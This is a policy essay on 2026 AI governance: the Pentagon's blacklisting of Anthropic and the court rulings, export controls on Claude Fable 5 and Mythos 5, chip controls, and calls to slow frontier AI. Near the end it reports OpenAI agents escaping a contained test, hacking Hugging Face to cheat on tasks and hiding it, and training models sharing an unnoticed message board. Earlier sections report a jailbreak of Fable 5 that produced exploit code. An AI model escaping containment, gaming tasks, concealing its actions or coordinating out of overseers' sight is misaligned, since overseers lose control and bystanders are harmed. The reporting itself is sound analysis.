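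The Pentagon's practical worry was that a constrained model might fail at a crucial moment. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). His court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had already stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked.

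That is a good reason to worry about trained refusals, but a weaker reason to remove the two bans, which were only written terms and could not make a model stop. The bans and trained refusals are still connected, because a company that objects strongly to some use could train a later version of its model to refuse it. The Pentagon tests each new model before installing it, but those tests might miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances.

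### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly technical. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. Even a system that was 99% accurate would pick about ten wrong targets in a thousand. On this view, the ban resembles a manufacturer's safety warning, and the company that trained the model is well placed to know its faults.

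Amodei argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". Much of what people do in public is legal to observe, so their privacy has partly depended on the labour it would take to observe everyone. A hundred analysts could not read every public post by every American and link each one to a name, a workplace and a set of friends. An AI model might do so with little human labour and without anyone breaking the law, in which case "all lawful uses" would permit surveillance that Congress never considered when it wrote the law.

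NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. This can support either side. If the Pentagon didn't want these uses, it could have accepted the bans, which would have barely restricted it. But then the bans also protected little, and Anthropic risked billions of dollars in revenue for them. The law professor Michael Dorf argues in Verdict that both uses may already be unlawful, but that Anthropic still had sound reasons to want its own explicit limits in the contract. Without them, he argues, a government that interprets the law in its own favour might decide for itself that a programme was legal, and keep it secret so that no court could disagree.

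The weakest point in Anthropic's case is that a company's judgement has no democratic standing. Another supplier might, for example, refuse to help defend an ally because its owner had investments elsewhere. The best answer is that the government can change suppliers, but this works less well when one company's model is much better than the others, because a refusal then comes closer to the "veto power" that Hegseth complained about.

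### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had issued designations under two laws. Judge Lin in California reviewed the designation under section 3252, a law from 2010. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reviewed the one under section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Notice & Comment, an administrative-law blog, describes the 2018 law as rarely used and notes that the Pentagon chose it over ordinary ways of ending a contract.

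Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one (D.C. Circuit, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

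| | California court, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Government actions under review | The designation, Trump's ban on use by all agencies, and Hegseth's ban on business with military contractors | The exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk under that law? | No | Yes |
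| Main reason the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No | Yes |

The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read this as referring to hidden attacks, so a company that openly insists on contract terms would not qualify. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, so it is easier to apply to an American company that means no harm. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the appeals court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words point to a narrower set of threats.

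The courts also judged different things. A customer may decline a supplier for almost any reason, but a government that also forbids its contractors to use that supplier, even for work unrelated to their government contracts, is punishing the supplier. Lin applied this distinction. She left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude but struck down measures that went much further. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

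The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld goes further than an ordinary decision not to renew a contract, because it keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems even when a contractor supplies it. However, it does not reach a contractor's unrelated business. The majority treated it as a judgement about military risk. "In our Republic", Katsas wrote, it is the president and the secretary who must balance such risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

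### Where the courts disagreed about the facts

One court found retaliation and the other did not. The wording of the laws can't explain this difference, because the Constitution protects a company from punishment for its opinions whichever law the government uses.

Lin relied on what officials wrote at the time. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" through the press. He warned that the company could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but the government later stopped defending that claim and did not answer the evidence that Anthropic had no such access. Lin added that threatening to compel Anthropic's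 services made little sense if officials believed it was a saboteur.

The majority in Washington concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported regulating AI. Some evidence supports this conclusion too. Anthropic had argued publicly for AI safety for years without losing its contracts, and Hegseth had ordered the "any lawful use" wording weeks before Amodei's statement.

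Anthropic refused the term and criticised the Pentagon's position on the same day, so the timing doesn't show which of the two prompted the response. The breadth of the response is better evidence. A dispute over a military contract could explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but it doesn't explain well why Trump ordered the Treasury and the housing finance agency to stop using it. Lin's account therefore fits the wider bans better, while the majority's is at least plausible for the Pentagon's own decision.

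Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a Republican appointee, dissented. Her dissent, as Clearinghouse summarises it, concerned whether Anthropic fell within the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, she had criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, while the two judges in the majority had stressed how unpredictable AI models are. Unpredictability is a reason for caution, but it applies to every supplier, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind.

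On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The case was still open in November. Morse expects the full court to take it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

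The designation affects companies beyond the Pentagon's direct suppliers while the case continues. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. Some may do so as a precaution, even where the law doesn't require it. Before Lin suspended the measures in March, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about them.

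### How the military used Claude

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that American forces had used Claude, through Palantir's software, during the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It later reported that they also used Claude in the strikes on Iran that began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. According to Fox News, the military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the Iran conflict and said that humans make the final decisions, but it did not name Claude.

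Neither report describes a use that Anthropic had banned. Planning a raid and sorting intelligence for an air strike are military uses, but they are neither surveillance of Americans nor weapons acting without human control. The use in Iran did not violate Trump's order either, because the order gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude.

One operation did cause an argument. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had "questioned", in a remark to a software supplier, the use of Claude during active operations, though his own memo called that use "clearly permitted" under the existing terms. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop the use. The D.C. Circuit's majority also mentions a disagreement over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation.

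There is evidence of extensive use that the contract allowed and of one disputed case, but no documented breach of either ban. The absence of a known breach is only weak evidence that none occurred, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used its model and most of the work was secret.

### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but said it had also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. Its ban on autonomous weapons applies where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, so the ban is only as strict as that law or policy. OpenAI also kept its models on cloud servers, where it can run its own safety systems. After criticism, it added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

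In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's protections as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor that had just won business from his company, so his opinion needs checking against the contract. OpenAI's approach has one advantage over Anthropic's, which is that a company running the model on servers it can monitor may notice a forbidden use. Anthropic had stricter terms but no way to check whether they were followed. But a company that can block a request during an operation is also closer to the kind of supplier the Pentagon said it feared.

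xAI accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work in February, according to press reports. Google, which had dropped its pledge against weapons work a year earlier, reportedly agreed in April to "any lawful government purpose". Its agreement is said to state that the AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, while giving Google no right to veto lawful decisions. A statement of intention is weaker than a ban, because a customer can depart from it without clearly breaking the contract.

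A group of OpenAI and Google employees disagreed with the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and filed a brief supporting the company in the D.C. Circuit. Their employers had a commercial reason to accept the terms that Anthropic had refused, and the designation gave them another by showing what could happen to a company that refused.

### Chinese military use of open-weight models

Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, breached a developer's terms more clearly. In a 2024 paper, they described how they had adapted Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, into ChatBIT, which they trained to answer questions on military subjects. Meta's terms banned military use, and the company said that the Chinese army had no permission to use its models. But the researchers could download Llama and run it on their own computers, so Meta could not enforce its terms by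 closing an account or withholding a contract payment.

The paper on ChatBIT shows that a written ban didn't stop researchers linked to China's army from using Llama. It doesn't show that Chinese units used ChatBIT, a research project, in operations. ChatBIT was also based on an early, fairly small version of Llama, so it isn't evidence that China's army had a frontier model from Meta.

Chinese developers have since published their own strong open-weight models. In 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle, the P60, that it said could drive itself using AI from DeepSeek. DeepSeek released its R1 model under a licence that doesn't ban military use. If the vehicle used a model released on those terms, Norinco broke no restriction, so the case is not evidence for the use claim.

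### Whether the safeguard held

ChatBIT fits the use claim, though the only safeguard against that use was a written ban, and anyone could download the model. The American case is harder to interpret. The Pentagon could have signed the contract, used Claude as it liked and relied on secrecy. Instead, it spent months demanding new wording, which suggests that it regarded the contract as a real constraint, or at least as a legal risk.

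But Anthropic's bans applied only to Claude, so once the Pentagon decided they were unacceptable, it could turn to companies with looser terms. This supports the weaker version of the claim, that safeguards seldom hold once a government thinks the stakes are high. The support would be stronger if the Pentagon had then used another company's model for one of the two banned purposes, but there is no public evidence that it has.

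The outcome also depended on how much the government needed the company. In April 2026, weeks after the designations, Anthropic briefed officials on its new Mythos model, and senior White House officials discussed working with the company on it. News reports said the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, had begun using the model. Lin cited this as a sign that the government did not really fear sabotage. It also suggests that a company with a much better model than its rivals can refuse some demands and still keep the government as a customer.

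The dispute became public partly because Anthropic could sue its own government and win in at least one court. A Chinese company that refused the People's Liberation Army would have much less chance of suing successfully, and outsiders might never hear of the refusal. A public record is also less likely when a supplier quietly gives in or an agency quietly accepts a limit. One lawsuit can't show which of these outcomes is most common.

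### Rivalry and domestic politics

Rivalry with other states explains less of the dispute than its military subject might suggest. When Trump and Hegseth gave their reasons at length on 27 February, neither named China or any other foreign country. They objected to a company telling the military what it could do and attacked the company's politics. Amodei's internal memo attributed the Pentagon's hostility to Anthropic's support for regulation and its failure to support Trump. The D.C. Circuit's majority rejected the first of those explanations, but it also traced the cause to a disagreement between an American company and its government.

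The war with Iran influenced the dispute more visibly than competition over AI did. In April, the appeals court cited the "active military conflict" as a reason not to interfere. Iran was not close to overtaking the United States in AI, so the conflict created pressure to keep military systems working rather than a race to build better ones.

Competition with China probably explains part of the Pentagon's general eagerness to use AI, but the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is harder to explain that way. Amodei also wants the United States to stay ahead of authoritarian states, and an official concerned mainly with China would hesitate to give up a model with "exquisite capabilities" over two uses that the Pentagon said it did not intend.

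Google's decision in 2018 not to renew its Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage allows a rough comparison, though AI mattered much less to the military then. Trump was president, and the Pentagon already named China as a leading military competitor. Officials found other suppliers and did not declare Google a security risk. Rivalry with China was present in both disputes, but the government tried to cut off only Anthropic from its other customers.

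## Who may use frontier AI: export controls, licences and open models

The Pentagon already had access to Claude when it argued with Anthropic over how it could use the model. Most governments first have to get access to a frontier model. The United States can make that harder for them, because American companies develop many of the best models and design most of the chips that run them.

### Three ways to get a frontier model

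A state can build its own frontier model, rent access to someone else's, or run an open-weight model.

Building its own frontier model gives a state the most control, since it chooses the model's safeguards. But this takes skilled engineers and a very large number of advanced chips, so export controls on chips are the main obstacle. A state that steals a model's parameters can skip the training, but it still needs chips to run the model.

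A state that rents access to a model sends requests to a company's servers and never holds the model's parameters. The company can check who the customer is, watch for misuse and close the account, and its government can order it to do so. The state can therefore lose access within hours.

A state can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. Once the parameters are public, neither the developer nor any government can take them back. Before then, the developer can decide not to publish them or leave dangerous material out of the training data. After publication, the main limits on a state's use of the model are that open-weight models trail the best closed ones and that running many copies takes many chips.

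### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in hacking and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

Three days later the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, he wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use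 the models. The government therefore cited rivalry between states as a reason to restrict the models, not to loosen safety rules.

The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The order came after security researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recounts that Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary about it, and that the whole affair took about a day. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July the head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau told Congress that other agencies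 had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If that is right, Chinese intelligence could get everything in the Amazon report from a Chinese model, despite the order. However, Anthropic was assessing a criticism of its own product. Officials may also have taken the finding as a sign that someone would soon discover a more dangerous way around the safeguards. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to such methods.

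### How the two models came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he credited the company with "significant progress". Nordqvist (2026), in *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model*, reports that the list includes more than 100 organisations and that the government did not explain how it chose them.

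On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his statement that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 returned only to approved American organisations. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government about access for its other American and foreign partners. The government therefore still influenced who could use Mythos 5 after dropping the licence requirement.

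The order did lead to some additional safety work. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique Amazon reported. It succeeds in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, as well as staff and computing power for testing them.

Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to how the government had acted. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a law sets out a transparent and fair process. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that would review the security of frontier models and could order remedies short of a full shutdown. The usual objection is that the industry would capture such an agency. Rasser answers that a form of capture already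 occurred in June, when the government acted on one company's unvalidated claim about another company's product.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* asks why the government singled out Anthropic, and mentions speculation that the Pentagon's supply-chain designation was a factor. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes another developer that also limited a release, offering its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. Anthropic, by contrast, received an order backed by the threat of prosecution.

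### Whether access to a model is an export

Export controls usually apply to something that leaves the country, but when someone in Paris uses Fable 5, the parameters stay on the server. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department regularly sends such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. As legal grounds, Lutnick cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries, including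 China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the fear of foreign intelligence services had some basis, given what the models could reportedly do. But the regulation applies to only a few named countries, so it is an odd basis for restricting Canadians and Japanese.

The government also has to show that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. American rules treat the "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to apply this to Fable 5, because users see the model's answers but never its parameters or code. In 2016 the export control bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not a release. It had already advised, in three opinions still on its website, that using software remotely is not an export.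 Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give the bureau power over remote access, and Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the bureau does not yet have that power.

The government's best reply is that a Chinese laboratory might reproduce some of Fable 5's abilities through distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Access to the model would then give away part of the technology. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Harvard Law Review responds that engineers can, with a lot of work, recover an ordinary program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude that version. This is a good legal argument, but it does little to show how much distillation helps a rival in practice.

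No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, used Fable 5 and sued on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company. The government could therefore try the same approach again.

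### How allies reacted

Under the order, a hospital in Toronto needed a licence, as did a Russian spy agency. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed overreliance on certain models and said, "It is never a good idea to have one option". The European Commission warned that such controls should not discriminate against partners, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) quotes the Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty". Xinhua is China's state news agency and has its own reasons to report a quarrel between the United States and its allies.

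Politicians who agree on little else responded by calling for Europe to control its own AI. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, names the French centrist Gabriel Attal, the French nationalist Jordan Bardella and the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders among them.

This ambition predates the order. The EU launched a programme to reduce its dependence on foreign technology at the beginning of June, before Lutnick wrote his letter. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes France and Germany replacing the American software company Palantir in their domestic intelligence services, but does not show that the order caused either change. It argues that full independence is unachievable, and predicts that Europe will move its national security data to European systems and keep using American technology for business.

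### Who received the strongest hacking models

Anthropic restricted access to its best hacking models before the government did. In April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that many other companies will have similar models within 6 to 12 months and may release them without adequate safeguards.

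Few governments were among the early users. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model in April, while Germany's cybersecurity agency had talks with Anthropic but no access. Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic’s Spooky AI Party* describes a Politico survey of eight agencies in continental Europe, which found frustration over access.

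On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. It did not publish a list, but Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) names 14 of the countries, citing the Financial Times. Eight are in Europe and the other six are Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, with none in Africa or Latin America.

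The new group also included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. After the 12 June order, some early partners kept Mythos Preview, but Anthropic told ENISA it would not get access after all. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* suggests that Anthropic was deciding case by case.

ENISA finally received Mythos 5 in September. Newman's (2026) *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* reports that OpenAI had by then given the agency two models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, and neither did the British institute, according to an insider cited in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

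Countries outside the programme still benefit when a partner repairs software that they also use. But they can't use the model to search their own systems, and they have no say in who can, because Anthropic and the US government decide that.

### Chip controls since 2022

American policy on selling AI chips to China has changed direction several times.

| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
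| October 2022 | Required licences to send China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them |
| October 2023 | Extended the rules to slower chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped chip exports by country and controlled the parameters of some models |
| April and May 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, and abandoned the Diffusion Rule |
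| July and August 2025 | Let Nvidia sell the H20 again in return for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Agreed to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case, with a 25% cut for the government |

The first export controls applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia kept selling to China by making a chip with slower connections, the H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, which Chinese companies could buy legally until the 2023 rules took effect.

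The later changes are hard to explain as a consistent effort to deny China advanced AI. A government with that aim would not ordinarily approve sales in return for a share of the revenue. Five months after making it possible for Chinese companies to buy the H200, the US government required a licence before any foreigner, including citizens of allied countries, could use Fable 5.

### How far behind China is

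China has much less computing power at its largest sites than the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use energy less efficiently. The comparison covers only one site in each country, so it does not measure the gap in total national computing power.

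The capability gap is smaller. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, though it doubts they will match Mythos 5 soon.

Hacking ability has spread quickly too. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks before release, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. Moonshot published the model's parameters in November, so any government with enough computers can now run it without asking Washington, Moonshot or anyone else. One test doesn't show that the model could carry out a real attack as well as Mythos 5 could.

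Distillation may explain how Chinese developers stay fairly close to American ones with fewer chips. *Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, by the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, describes it as almost certain that laboratories such as DeepSeek caught up largely through distillation. If so, chip controls leave developers an important way to catch up, and the American companies that sell access to their models have to block it themselves.

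Having fewer chips still limits what a state can do with a good model. A spy agency that wants to search ten thousand networks at once needs to run many copies, and each copy needs computing power. Huawei can supply some of it. *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), an article on the news site TechNode, reports DeepSeek's statement that its V4.1 Flash model already handles substantial live traffic on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. This is not evidence that Huawei's chips can train a frontier model, because training a model is harder than running a finished one, but a state that downloads an open-weight model only needs to run it.

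### Whether denial buys time for safety

Supporters of export controls argue that keeping advanced AI from rivals gives the leading country time to make it safe. This can work only if the controls slow rivals down and someone uses the time gained to work on safety.

Project Glasswing is the best example of a lead used for safety. Its partners had a powerful tool for finding software flaws before most attackers had one, and they used it to repair software. Anthropic says that checking and fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them, so each additional month is useful. The June order reduced this head start for anyone who lost access. If the head start lasts six months, a defender loses about a tenth of it in an 18-day shutdown.

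There is less evidence that the time gained from chip controls has gone into safety. Slowing China does not stop American companies from competing with one another. In Gan's model, three laboratories race dangerously fast even without a foreign rival. Chip controls may therefore preserve a lead that no company uses to improve safety.

Critics reply that denying access hardens the rivalry and pushes other countries to build their own technology. China's effort to make its own chips is older than the 2022 controls, since the government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and the United States began restricting sales to Huawei in 2019. But those controls gave Chinese companies that preferred Nvidia's chips a strong reason to buy Huawei's, and each sale gives Huawei more money and experience. Even so, Epoch AI's estimate suggests that the Chinese substitute was still far behind after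 four years of controls.

So controls can slow China now and make it less dependent later. Which effect matters more depends partly on when the most dangerous AI arrives. A two-year delay could be very valuable if that AI arrives in 2028 but much less valuable if it arrives in 2045, when China might have a chip industry that no American rule could restrict. Controls may also increase hostility, and in *Racing to the Precipice* a longer lead makes the race safer only if enmity does not grow by a larger proportion. Controls can also be leverage for an agreement, but only if the government is willing to lift them.

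The June order is clearer evidence of a backlash, because allied leaders cited it as a reason to seek alternatives. Their statements have not yet produced data centres or frontier models, and a chip factory takes years to build. But losing allies' goodwill could weaken the controls on China. The German Marshall Fund points out that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea supply essential parts of the chip industry, and that no credible system of controls can work without them.

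### The non-proliferation bargain

Governments could also offer technology in return for restraint. The main precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted international inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed other members to help them obtain it. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them but promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

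The bargain appeals to a country that wants electricity or medical isotopes more than a bomb, because it can get most of the benefits without paying for a weapons programme. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The treaty isn't the only reason, since many members relied on American protection or had never wanted the bomb. The treaty also had serious failures. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

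Sharing technology can also help a country build what the supplier fears. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada could stop further help, but India kept the reactor.

Renting out an AI model avoids part of this problem. The supplier keeps the parameters, can watch for forbidden uses and can end access within hours. But the supplier's power to end access also makes the offer less attractive. In June 2026 allied countries that had broken no agreement lost access to Fable 5 in a single evening. A government that gave up its own AI programme in return for access would want protection against that, and could ask for a treaty limiting when the supplier may cut it off or for a copy of the model on its own territory. A copy would recreate the problem of the Indian reactor, because the recipient could keep using it after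 breaking its promise.

Open-weight models weaken the bargain further, because a country might promise not to build a frontier model and then download one that is only months behind. Inspectors could check large data centres more easily than the software running inside them, so an agreement would probably have to limit computing power as well as training.

At a G7 summit in France in June 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI asked world leaders to form a coalition led by the United States. According to the German Marshall Fund, coalition members would get structured access to advanced models, while controls would keep chips from adversaries. The plan could persuade allies that they don't need their own frontier models, but it offers China nothing in return for restraint.

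China would be unlikely to accept the terms that the Non-Proliferation Treaty set for countries without nuclear weapons. Its companies already build models close to the frontier, so its position is more like that of the five nuclear powers, which the treaty allowed to keep their weapons. An offer of technology in return for restraint is more plausible for countries that have not yet decided whether to build frontier AI. The United States and China would need limits that apply to both.

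## The 2026 attempts to slow frontier AI by agreement

Limits on AI in both the United States and China would require rivals to hold back together. In 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies said publicly that they wanted to slow down, making the year a test of whether competitors who want restraint can achieve it. They did not agree on a slowdown, but six companies promised new safety controls, and the White House took steps to set up an AI hotline with China.

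### The calls for restraint

In June Anthropic proposed creating an option to pause frontier AI development in a way that others could verify. Without verification, each company would have to trust its rivals to stop. The same month, Amodei called for binding regulation. He compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted compulsory technical testing modelled on Federal Aviation Administration rules. Anthropic had previously supported laws that mainly required disclosure, such as California's SB 53.

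In July more than 1,100 AI workers signed a petition on preparing to slow down. The request was modest, because preparing burdens a company much less than slowing down does. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the discussion in August was about when a slowdown would be prudent and whether preparing for one made sense.

An accident at OpenAI made the discussion more urgent. During a cybersecurity test, a swarm of the company's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Martin explains in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the agents broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their tasks and concealed what they were doing. Mowshowitz adds that models in training at OpenAI had for months shared what amounted to a message board, and that the company discovered this only after the hack.

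Months before the accident, OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity, according to a New York Times report that Duball recounts in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. According to company emails, executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. This haste would fit the erosion claim if the executives were worried about China, but Duball does not say why they were in a hurry, and they may have been worried about OpenAI's close competitors at home.

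In September Anthropic reported several attempts to misuse its models. According to one of the resulting headlines, listed in Hendrix's *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (2026), Iran had used Claude to target US Navy warships. If that is right, a hostile government got useful work out of a frontier model against its maker's wishes. This supports the use claim, although Anthropic detected the use.

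### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown what badly behaved agents might do if they were more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

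In January, Amodei had considered a slowdown impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed, according to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. That problem remained in September, but by then he had come to think that the danger of haste was greater.

He also answered an old objection to slowing down, that nobody would know what to do with the extra time. He thinks the objection was right in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently as agents, and studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models go wrong in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes that an extra year or two of research on them, before models become critically capable, could greatly reduce the risk.

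His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
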